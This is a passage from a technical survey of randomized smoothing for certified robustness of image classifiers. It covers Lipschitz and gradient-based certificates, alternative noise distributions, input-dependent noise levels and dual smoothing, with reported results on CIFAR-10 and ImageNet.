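| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | none | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |

Training with noise makes both networks much flatter near the images. But for ResNet-110 the guaranteed constant is so large that the adjusted radius would equal the ordinary one.

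A proved local Lipschitz constant wouldn't be enough either, because the bound on p uses the slope of f wherever the noise lands. At σ = 0.12, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has length about 6.7, so almost no noisy samples land within 0.15 of the image.

The main experiment used the LiResNet trained with noise of 0.5, smoothed at σ = 0.12, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The adjusted certified accuracy came closer to the accuracy under a 40-step gradient attack, though the paper shows the results only as curves. Delattre and colleagues describe the adjusted radii as approximations meant to explain the gap between certified and measured robustness. They note that the attack should have targeted the smoothed classifier directly, so the measured robustness is probably too high and the gap looks larger than it is.

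We can get a valid certificate for this network by using the guaranteed constant, L = 6, throughout. At p = 0.5, the slope limit is then about 8% below 1/σ, compared with 15% for L = 4.

### Less variance in the samples

A flatter base classifier can also reduce the number of noisy copies needed to estimate the average score, by limiting how much the scores vary from copy to copy. By the Gaussian–Poincaré inequality, the variance of f(x + ε) is at most σ²L². Any quantity between 0 and 1 has variance at most 0.25, so the inequality is weak unless Lσ is well below ½. For L = 4 and σ = 0.12, it gives a bound of 0.23.

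The Clopper–Pearson limit works only for votes, so it can't take advantage of this. Delattre and colleagues average soft scores and use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which puts the true average within

√(2S·ln(2/α)/n) + 7·ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1))

of the sample average, where S is the variance measured in the sample. With 10,000 samples, α = 0.001 and an average of 0.9, scores with a standard deviation of 0.1 give a lower limit of 0.894. Votes have a standard deviation of 0.3 at that average, and Clopper–Pearson gives them 0.890. Votes do better when they are unanimous. Clopper–Pearson then certifies 3.2σ, while the second term of the Bernstein formula caps the radius at 2.9σ.

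The variance depends heavily on how the classifier turns its raw class scores, or logits, into probabilities. Take two classes with logits 0.6 and 0.2:

- Hardmax gives everything to the top class: 1 and 0.
- Softmax, the usual choice, gives 0.60 and 0.40.
- Sparsemax, which picks the closest list of probabilities to the logits, gives 0.70 and 0.30.

Hardmax produces the largest margins but can greatly increase the variance. If a score is 0.49 on half of the noisy copies and 0.51 on the other half, its variance is 0.0001, and rounding it to 0 or 1 raises the variance to 0.25. Softmax keeps the variance low but shrinks the margins, and sparsemax is a compromise between the two. For two classes, sparsemax is a clipped ramp in the difference between the logits. Softmax and sparsemax can both be moved towards hardmax by dividing the logits by a lower temperature first.

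Delattre and colleagues let the data decide. For each image they draw a small first batch of noisy copies, try all three maps with 50 temperatures from 0.01 to 50, and keep the combination with the largest radius. They then compute the certificate from new samples. They applied this without retraining to an existing smoothed classifier that pairs a diffusion denoiser with a vision transformer:

| Radius | CIFAR-10, votes | CIFAR-10, chosen map | ImageNet, votes | ImageNet, chosen map |
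|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 88.5% | 79.9% | 80.7% |
| 0.5 | 58.3% | 60.2% | 69.6% | 69.8% |
| 1.0 | 29.9% | 32.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

This certificate does not use a Lipschitz constant, because the method measures the variance instead of bounding it in advance. It therefore works for networks whose Lipschitz constants are unknown.

Choosing the map separately for each image does weaken the guarantee. The 1/σ bound covers one fixed function, here the base classifier with the map chosen at x. At a perturbed input the procedure may choose another map and so average a different function, which may favour another class. Using one map for all images would avoid the problem. (Soft scores also satisfy the sharper Bakry–Ledoux gradient bound, which this method doesn't use.)

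### Using the gradient at the input

We can also learn the length G of the gradient of the smoothed probability p at x. Levine and colleagues found the best possible certificate from p(x) and G.

The worst classifier is now a slab, as in the earlier example with zero gradient, but x needn't be at its centre. When the gradient is fixed as well as p, the threshold on the likelihood ratio is a linear function of u·ε instead of a constant. The ratio itself is exponential in u·ε, so it crosses this line at most twice, and the "yes" region lies between two parallel boundaries.

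Let a be the share of the noise beyond the boundary behind x, on the side away from the perturbation. The gradient determines a through

I(a + p) − I(a) = σG

and after a move δ the smoothed probability is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(a + p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − ‖δ‖₂/σ)

If the gradient is as large as possible, a is 0, the slab becomes a half-space, and we get the ordinary bound. A smaller gradient forces some of the "no" region to lie behind x, so p falls more slowly. Setting the lower bound to ½ gives these radii:

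| p | Largest possible gradient | Half of that | Zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.39σ | 0.68σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.43σ | 1.64σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.43σ | 2.58σ |

Even a zero gradient increases the radius only modestly when p is high. The gradient can vanish with the "no" votes split between just two opposite sides of x, which is nearly the same as halving their number. Levine and colleagues present this modest gain as a negative result because their certificate is tight, so no other method that uses only p and its gradient can give a larger radius.

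*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* independently derived the same L2 certificate and also mapped the whole region certified as safe. This region is convex and symmetric around the gradient. It extends furthest along the gradient, where p rises, and least in the opposite direction, which sets the L2 radius. A large gradient therefore enlarges the region in other directions without increasing the L2 radius. At the largest possible gradient, the base classifier must be a half-space classifier, so every point on its "yes" side is safe.

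In principle, one could use higher derivatives as well. The paper proves that the Taylor series of a smoothed probability at any single point converges to that probability everywhere, so knowing every derivative at x would determine the exact region where the top class keeps its majority. But each derivative has to be estimated from noisy samples, and estimating even the first takes a lot of computation.

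### The cost of measuring the gradient

A smaller gradient gives a larger radius, so a valid certificate needs an upper confidence limit on G. (Levine and colleagues write "lower bound" here, but their theorem gives the upper limit.) The L2 certificate needs only the gradient's length. Estimating the full vector would take about 10 billion samples per image on CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion on ImageNet, according to *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*.

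Levine and colleagues take independent pairs of noise vectors ε and ε′, and average (ε·ε′) f(x + ε) f(x + ε′). The expected value is σ⁴G². With n pairs in d dimensions and failure probability η, the upper limit exceeds the sample average by

4σ²√(d·ln(1/η)/n)

For p = 0.9, σ⁴G² can't exceed σ²I(0.9)², which is about 0.031σ², so a margin larger than that is useless. With η = 0.001, reducing the margin to that size takes about 11 million samples for a 7 × 7 image and about 700 million for CIFAR-10. This agrees with the experiments on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, where the radii didn't grow significantly until the number of samples reached 10 million.

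*Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* gives an estimator that needs far fewer samples, with the number growing with √d instead of d. It splits the samples into two halves, averages ε(f(x + ε) − ½) over each, and takes the dot product of the two averages, which uses every pairing between the halves instead of n separate pairs. By the paper's formula, 200,000 samples on CIFAR-10 can bring the upper limit on σG down to about 0.04 if the true gradient is near zero. At p = 0.9, where the largest possible value is 0.175, this would raise the radius from 1.28σ to about 1.54σ.

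Even with that many samples, the paper found only marginal gains in L2 certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 using the networks of Cohen and colleagues. One likely reason is that many images have p close to 1, where a small gradient adds little. Levine and colleagues explain their own weaker results at low noise this way. The gains were much larger for L1 perturbations and for those that change only the red channel, because these attacks often can't use the worst L2 direction.

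### Sampling in opposite pairs

Levine and colleagues also proposed dipole smoothing to avoid the dependence on dimension. It runs the classifier on x + ε and x − ε for each noise vector ε and records how often both outputs are the class being certified. If the points classified differently tend to come in opposite pairs around x, no perturbation can move x towards all of them at once.

At p = 0.9, the radius is 1.64σ if every "no" has a "no" opposite it, and the usual 1.28σ if none does. If the two votes in a pair are unrelated, both are "yes" 81% of the time and the radius is 1.31σ, only 2% larger than usual. The method also halves the number of independent samples and makes α cover two confidence limits, so when all the votes agree, the radius shrinks slightly, for example from 1.91 to 1.89 at σ = 0.5.

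On CIFAR-10, 100,000 samples were enough for dipole smoothing to help at noise levels of 0.25 and above. On ImageNet it gave modest improvements, mainly with a million samples. Images with small radii benefited most.

### Diffusion models as classifiers

Some classifiers already contain a Gaussian average, so one can prove a Lipschitz constant for them without adding an outer layer of smoothing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proved one for diffusion classifiers in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*. These classifiers use a diffusion model that has learned to remove noise from an image given its class. To classify an image x, they add noise to it at many levels, denoise each noisy image once for each possible class, and choose the class for which the denoised images are closest to x.

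For class y and noise level σ_t, the score depends on the average of ‖h − x‖₂², where h is the cleaned image. Expanding the square gives three parts:

E‖h‖₂² − 2E[h]·x + ‖x‖₂²

The last part is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The model's only input is the noisy image, and its output has pixel values between 0 and 1, so E‖h‖₂² and E[h] are Gaussian averages of bounded functions. Moving the derivative onto the Gaussian density, as in Stein's formula, gives a bound on how fast these averages change, however steep the network is.

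The resulting radii are small, with an average of 0.156 on CIFAR-10, and Chen and colleagues find that no image can get a radius above 0.39. Their bound uses the looser constant √(2/π) from Salman and colleagues' first lemma, and Delattre and colleagues note that their own sharper constant could replace it. That would nearly double the radii, to a maximum of about 0.75 and an average of about 0.30, though the bound would still be linear.

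Chen and colleagues therefore returned to ordinary smoothing. They adapted the diffusion classifier to label noisy images, used it as the base classifier, and took a majority vote over 10,000 noisy copies. In their best version, the model cleans the noisy image without a class label. It then adds more noise, cleans the result once for each class, and compares these images with the first cleaned one.

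On 512 CIFAR-10 images, this method certified 82.2% at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5, 54.5% at 0.75 and 38.2% at 1. It certifies a much higher percentage than the later smoothing method of Hedayatnia and colleagues at radii 0.25 and 0.5, but a much lower one at radius 1. It also certifies at least as high a percentage as the Lipschitz network LipNeXt at every radius that Hu and colleagues report, although the difference at radius 0.14 is within the sampling error.

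With 10,000 noisy copies, 1,000 noise levels and ten classes, the method runs the network 100 million times per image. (The paper gives a figure of one billion, ten times the result of its own formula.) Chen and colleagues reduce the number of runs by using the same noisy samples for every class, so much of the random variation cancels when the classes are compared. For ImageNet, which they shrank to 64 by 64 pixels, they also discard unlikely classes early. With 1,000 noisy copies per image, they certified 46.3% of images at radius 0.25 and 32.8% at radius 1.

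These accuracies are higher because the base classifier labels noisy images more consistently. The certificate is still the standard one, computed from votes alone, and doesn't use the Lipschitz constant proved in the paper.

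## Does the bound survive other kinds of noise?

The certificates so far assume Gaussian noise with the same σ in every coordinate and at every input. Other noise also limits how fast a smoothed probability p can change, but the limit depends on p differently, so another function must replace Φ⁻¹. Letting σ vary with the input causes a more serious problem, because moving the input then changes the noise.

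### A recipe for any noise

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, turned the gradient argument of Salman and colleagues into a general recipe, the differential method:

1. Choose how to measure perturbations, for example by L2 or L1 distance.
2. For each p, find G(p), the fastest rate at which a smoothed probability of p can rise per unit of distance. The maximum is over all directions and all base classifiers with that p.
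3. Integrate 1/G from ½ to p_A:

R = ∫ dp/G(p), with p running from ½ to p_A

G(p) is the fastest that p can change with distance, so 1/G(p) is the least distance needed per unit of change in p. The integral of 1/G(p) from ½ to p_A is therefore the least distance needed to lower p from p_A to ½. The same limit applies to rises and falls, because reversing a small move turns a rise into a fall.

The integral also gives the Lipschitz score. Let H(p) be the integral of 1/G from ½ to p. Its derivative is 1/G(p), so H(p(x)) changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The one-class radius is H(p_A), and the margin rule gives a two-class radius of (H(p_A) − H(p_B))/2.

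To find G, write the noise density as a constant times e^(−ψ(z)). Stein's formula then becomes

u·∇p(x) = E[(u·∇ψ(ε)) f(x + ε)]

By the exchange argument, the worst base classifier outputs "yes" on the noise vectors with the highest u·∇ψ(ε). For Gaussian noise, ψ(z) = ‖z‖₂²/(2σ²), so this ranks the noise vectors by u·ε and gives G(p) = I(p)/σ, where I is the Gaussian profile. Since 1/I is the derivative of Φ⁻¹, integrating 1/G from 1/2 to p_A gives σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the standard radius.

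### Laplace and uniform noise against L1 perturbations

An L1 bound limits the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. For a very small perturbation of fixed L1 size, the change in p is proportional to a weighted average of its rates of change along the separate coordinates, so the worst perturbation changes only one of them. We therefore only need to consider one coordinate of the noise, say ε₁.

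Laplace noise of scale b has density e^(−|z|/b)/(2b) in each coordinate. The derivative of ψ is 1/b where ε₁ is positive and −1/b where it is negative. If p is at most ½, the worst classifier puts all its "yes" votes on the positive side, and p rises at the rate p/b. If p is above ½, the positive side is full and the remaining p − ½ has to go on the negative side, where it counts against the rise. The rate is then (½ − (p − ½))/b = (1 − p)/b. Together,

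G(p) = min(p, 1 − p)/b

and integrating b/(1 − p) from ½ to p_A gives

R = −b·log(2(1 − p_A))

where log is the natural logarithm.

Uniform noise on [−λ, λ] fills a cube with sides of length 2λ. The density is constant inside the cube, so ψ has no slope there and the change in p comes entirely from the faces. If the cube moves by r along one axis, a fraction r/(2λ) of it enters new territory and the same fraction leaves old territory. At worst, f returns "yes" throughout the new part and "no" throughout the old part, so G(p) = 1/(2λ) for every p between 0 and 1. The radius is

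R = 2λ(p_A − ½)

The derivation with ψ needs a density without jumps, so Yang and colleagues prove a separate version of the method that covers uniform noise.

| Noise in each coordinate | G(p) | Score that replaces σΦ⁻¹(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ | σΦ⁻¹(p) itself |
| Laplace, scale b | min(p, 1 − p)/b | b·log(2p) up to ½, −b·log(2(1 − p)) above |
| Uniform on [−λ, λ] | 1/(2λ) | 2λ(p − ½) |

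Uniform noise is the case where a linear bound is the right one, because the smoothed probability needs no transform other than rescaling.

Each score in the table is the inverse CDF of a single noise coordinate. Yang and colleagues prove that this holds against L1 perturbations whenever the coordinates are independent and share a symmetric, log-concave density. The derivative of ψ then never decreases as ε₁ increases, so a half-space perpendicular to the ε₁ axis is a worst case. G(p) is the density of ε₁ at the boundary of that half-space, and integrating its reciprocal gives the inverse CDF. The half-space is still a worst case after a small move, so the radius is the best possible.

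With heavier-tailed noise, adding up the rates in the differential method still gives a valid radius, but a larger one may be possible. If ψ rises steeply near zero and flattens further out, as √|z| does, the worst "yes" region for p below ½ is a slab that starts at x and extends a limited distance to one side. Once the input moves, that slab no longer starts at the input, and a different region becomes the worst case. The level set method, also from Yang and colleagues, computes the exact worst case for a finite move, but it needs noise with enough symmetry. Yang and colleagues found that where both methods apply, they give almost identical radii in high dimensions.

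To compare the formulas, give each kind of noise a standard deviation of 0.5, which means b = 0.354 and λ = 0.866. The L1 radii are:

| p_A | Gaussian | Laplace | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.38 | 0.85 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 2.20 | 0.86 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius for uncertain predictions, but its radius cannot exceed λ. Laplace noise gives the largest radius for nearly unanimous votes.

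The formulas alone can't decide which noise is best, since p_A depends on how well the base classifier handles each kind. Yang and colleagues trained networks for each noise distribution at a range of noise levels and took the best certified accuracy at each L1 radius:

| L1 radius | ImageNet, Laplace | ImageNet, uniform | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-10, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
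| 1 | 40% | 49% | 39% | 59% |
| 2 | 26% | 42% | 16% | 43% |
| 4 | 14% | 25% | 3% | 18% |

Uniform noise also did much better than Gaussian noise. A theorem in the same paper partly explains this. It compares noise distributions whose level sets, the regions where the density exceeds a given value, have the same volumes. G(½) is smallest when these regions are cubes for L1 perturbations and balls for L2 perturbations. The theorem covers only predictions that are barely correct, with p near ½. In the L2 experiments, other noise with ball-shaped level sets performed about as well as Gaussian noise but never better.

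*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) obtains the Lipschitz constant 1/(2λ) with a different method, which can avoid sampling. For each pixel, with values from 0 to 1, the method draws a threshold uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ is at least ½. The base classifier receives only which side of its threshold each pixel is on. Changing pixel i by δᵢ moves it across its threshold with probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The chance that any pixel crosses is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), so p can't change by more than that. This bound holds even if the thresholds depend on one another, so the method can choose them jointly to make the average easy to compute exactly.

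### A limit for L∞ perturbations

The L∞ length of a perturbation is its largest change to any single coordinate. A perturbation that changes every coordinate by t has L2 length t√d, so an L2 radius of R guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√d. On CIFAR-10, an L2 radius of 0.64 gives an L∞ radius of 0.012, or about 3 of the 255 brightness levels.

Changing the noise can't remove the factor √d. Yang and colleagues prove that if a certificate uses only p_A, and p_A isn't too far above ½, the L∞ radius is at most a constant divided by √d. Gaussian noise is therefore the best choice up to a constant factor. The theorem concerns two-class classifiers and assumes that smoothing preserves some information, meaning that for any two inputs at least one unit apart, some base classifier has clearly different smoothed probabilities at the two inputs. It also covers noise whose distribution varies with the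 input in any way.

### Unequal variances

Gaussian noise can also have a different standard deviation σᵢ in each coordinate. Dividing coordinate i by σᵢ turns this into ordinary noise with σ = 1, for which the probit score is 1-Lipschitz. In the original units, a perturbation δ then has the length

√((δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δ_d/σ_d)²)

and the probit score changes by at most 1 per unit of this length. Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues (2021), in *ANCER*, prove this for Gaussian noise with any invertible covariance matrix.

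The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends σᵢΦ⁻¹(p_A) along coordinate i. In two dimensions, with σ₁ = 0.25, σ₂ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, it extends 0.32 along the first coordinate and 1.28 along the second. The smallest σᵢ limits the largest L2 ball inside the ellipsoid, which here has radius 0.32.

The ellipsoid has the same area as a disc of radius 0.64. Eiras and colleagues use such volume-based radii to compare regions of different shapes. A larger volume is useful if the base classifier is insensitive to changes in some directions. Against an adversary who can choose any direction, the guaranteed radius is only that of the largest ball inside the ellipsoid. The same change of units works for uniform noise, where the region is a stretched L1 ball.

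### Why σ(x) can't go into the standard formula

The proof of the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) assumes the same noise level σ at every input, so σ(x)Φ⁻¹(p_A) is not generally a valid radius when the noise level varies with the input. Varying it would be useful because more noise allows larger radii for inputs far from a decision boundary, while inputs close to one need less noise to keep their class.

Applying the Lipschitz bound with a noise level σ(x) that depends on the input doesn't give a valid certificate, because the bound compares p at x and at x + δ under the same noise. It shows that the prediction at x + δ would stay the same under noise of level σ(x), but the deployed classifier uses σ(x + δ) there. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same objection to earlier methods with input-dependent noise.

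A very small difference in σ between nearby inputs can change the prediction. Suppose again that A is a ball centred on x that holds 90% of the noise in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, with σ = 0.5. The formula gives a certified radius of 0.64. But if σ is 2% higher at a point very close to x, the noise vectors there are slightly longer and only 39% of them stay in the ball, so the prediction changes. If σ is 5% higher, only 0.6% of them stay in the ball.

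This happens because the length of the noise is about σ√d, with a spread of only about 0.7σ however large d is. If two noise levels differ by a fraction much larger than 1/√(2d), which is 1.3% for CIFAR-10, a base classifier can tell them apart by the length of the noise alone.

Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, derived the exact worst case when the noise level depends on the input. Let σ₀ be the noise level at x and σ₁ the level at the perturbed input. When these differ, the ‖ε‖₂² terms in the likelihood ratio no longer cancel, so the worst-case boundary is a sphere instead of a plane. The rival class's region is the inside of the sphere if σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, and the outside if σ₁ is larger.

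They then proved that, when σ₁ is less than σ₀, no certificate based on p_A and the two noise levels is possible if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−log(1 − p_A)/d))

The distance between the inputs doesn't appear in this condition, so it rules out a certificate even for inputs that are arbitrarily close. A slightly sharper version gives these minimum values of σ₁/σ₀:

| p_A | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
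| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |

A ratio above the minimum doesn't guarantee a certificate. For CIFAR-10 with p_A = 0.9, the actual cutoff is about 0.984, and it moves closer to 1 as the distance between the inputs grows.

A valid certificate is still possible if σ changes slowly. Súkeník and colleagues require the logarithm of σ to change by at most r per unit of distance, so at distance R, σ lies between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). They show that only these two extremes need checking. The certified radius is the largest R up to which the worst-case probability of the rival class stays below ½ at both extremes.

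The rate r has to be very small. Under a Gaussian approximation to the worst case, for CIFAR-10 with σ₀ = 0.5, r = 0.01 shortens the radius by about 7%, and r = 0.05 shortens it by more than half. At r = 0.01, σ doubles only over a distance of about 70, which is longer than the diagonal of the space of CIFAR-10 images (about 55).

### A Lipschitz constant for varying noise

Bergstrom, Sager and Anderson, in *Certifiably Robust Input-Dependent Randomized Smoothing via Lipschitz Standard Deviation Networks*, return to the gradient. When σ depends on x, the derivative of p has an additional term:

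∇p(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)]/σ² + (∇σ/σ³) · E[(‖ε‖₂² − dσ²) f(x + ε)]

The new term is largest when the "yes" votes go to the longest noise vectors, or to the shortest ones if σ falls in the direction of the move. Bounding the two terms separately and dividing by the Gaussian profile gives the theorem. It has three assumptions:

- σ is Lipschitz, with constant Lip(σ).
- σ(x) is never below some σ_min > 0.
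- Every smoothed probability lies between p_min and 1 − p_min, and the function K below is decreasing over that range.

The probit score is then Lipschitz with constant

L = (1/σ_min) · (1 + 2·Lip(σ)·K(p_min)), where K(p) = q·χ(q)/φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

Here ‖ε‖₂²/σ² has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, χ is the density of that distribution, and q is the value that ‖ε‖₂²/σ² exceeds with probability p. If σ is constant, Lip(σ) = 0 and L is the usual 1/σ. The margin rule then gives the certified radius.

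The assumptions on σ and the probabilities are easy to enforce. A neural network can compute σ(x) if its layers have limited norms and its last step adds σ_min to a nonnegative output. Mixing a little of every class into the base classifier's scores keeps the smoothed probabilities away from 0 and 1. Bergstrom and colleagues prove that K is decreasing over some range around ½, but they rely on a graph for the wide range used in their experiment.

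The factor K makes the constant large. The chi-squared distribution is approximately Gaussian with mean d and standard deviation √(2d), so at moderate p, K is close to d/√(2d) = √(d/2). For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, K is about 20.

The experiment used σ_min = 0.65, Lip(σ) = 0.5 and p_min = 10⁻⁷. At that p_min, K is about 21.6, which gives

L = (1 + 2 × 0.5 × 21.6)/0.65 ≈ 34.7

Two probit scores can differ by at most 5.2 − (−5.2) = 10.4, so no input can have a certified radius above 10.4/(2 × 34.7) ≈ 0.15.

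With the stated settings, the certified accuracy curve of Bergstrom and colleagues should fall to zero at a radius of 0.15. This is inconsistent with their published results. The plot's horizontal axis runs to 3.0, and they report that their method matches ordinary smoothing with σ = 1 at large radii. For the theorem to certify even one input at radius 2, Lip(σ) would have to be at most 0.016, about a thirtieth of the stated value. Leaving out the term with K would allow radii up to 3.4.

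A better proof couldn't reduce the constant much, because some base classifiers have a probit score with a slope of about √(1 + 2d × 0.5²)/0.65 ≈ 30 at a point where σ = 0.65 and the gradient of σ has length 0.5. The theorem also divides by σ_min everywhere, so raising σ(x) above σ_min increases a radius only if it widens the margin between the probit scores. More noise usually narrows that margin.

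### Keeping σ constant near each input

The standard formula remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball. One way to ensure this is to store a region around each input as it arrives and use a single noise distribution within it. Eiras and colleagues do this with a separate ellipsoid for each input, chosen to have the largest possible volume. Using the networks of Cohen and colleagues, they certified 77% of CIFAR-10 images at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 62% for a single σ chosen for each input and 51% for fixed noise. On ImageNet at radius 1, the figures were 62%, 46% and 41%.

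With this approach, the system has to search its stored regions for every new input, and its answers can depend on the order in which inputs arrive. In their reported results, Eiras and colleagues counted the classifier as abstaining whenever two regions overlapped. They recommend the method for offline uses where speed is unimportant.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* needs no memory, because it treats the choice of noise level as another classification problem:

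1. A smoothed classifier with fixed noise chooses σ from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Its certificate gives a radius R_σ within which that choice can't change.
2. A second smoothed classifier labels the image using the chosen σ. Its ordinary certificate gives a radius R_c.
3. The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

The noise level σ is constant inside the final radius, so the usual 1/σ bound applies there, however σ changes outside it. Each certificate fails with probability α/2, so the total failure probability is at most α. The proof checker Lean can also verify a version of the paper's proofs.

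The restrictions found by Súkeník and colleagues apply only when σ differs between the two inputs, so keeping σ constant avoids them. The paper attributes the restrictions to the Neyman–Pearson lemma and says that a Lipschitz proof avoids them, but the two proofs give the same bound for fixed noise, so the Neyman–Pearson proof would work just as well.

To train the first classifier, the researchers label each training image with the noise level that gives it the largest radius, estimated from 100 noisy copies. They use soft labels, which penalise a poor choice less if its radius is close to the largest. They then fine-tune the second classifier on the noise levels the first selects.

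The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Multiscale is an earlier method that tries several noise levels and uses the largest one that certifies the input. The networks in the fixed-noise columns were not fine-tuned.

| Radius | Fixed σ = 0.25 | Fixed σ = 0.5 | Fixed σ = 1 | Multiscale | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.6% | 73.5% | 48.0% | 76.5% | 70.5% |
| 0.5 | 57.0% | 49.5% | 32.2% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
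| 0.75 | 35.3% | 38.2% | 25.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| 1.25 | 0% | 19.5% | 14.5% | 16.0% | 17.8% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 6.7% |

The dual method beats Multiscale at every radius in the table except 0. Fixed noise with σ = 0.5 does better than the dual method up to radius 1.25, but with 10,000 samples it can't certify anything beyond about 1.6. The dual method certifies some images at every radius in the table and beats all the other methods at radius 2. It took 22.6 seconds to certify an image, about 60% longer than fixed noise.

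On ImageNet, the dual method certified 33.6% of images at radius 1.5 and 17.0% at radius 2. Fixed noise did better at both, certifying 34.8% at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.5 and 24.0% at radius 2 with σ = 1. Someone who cares about only one radius would therefore do better to choose a single σ for it.
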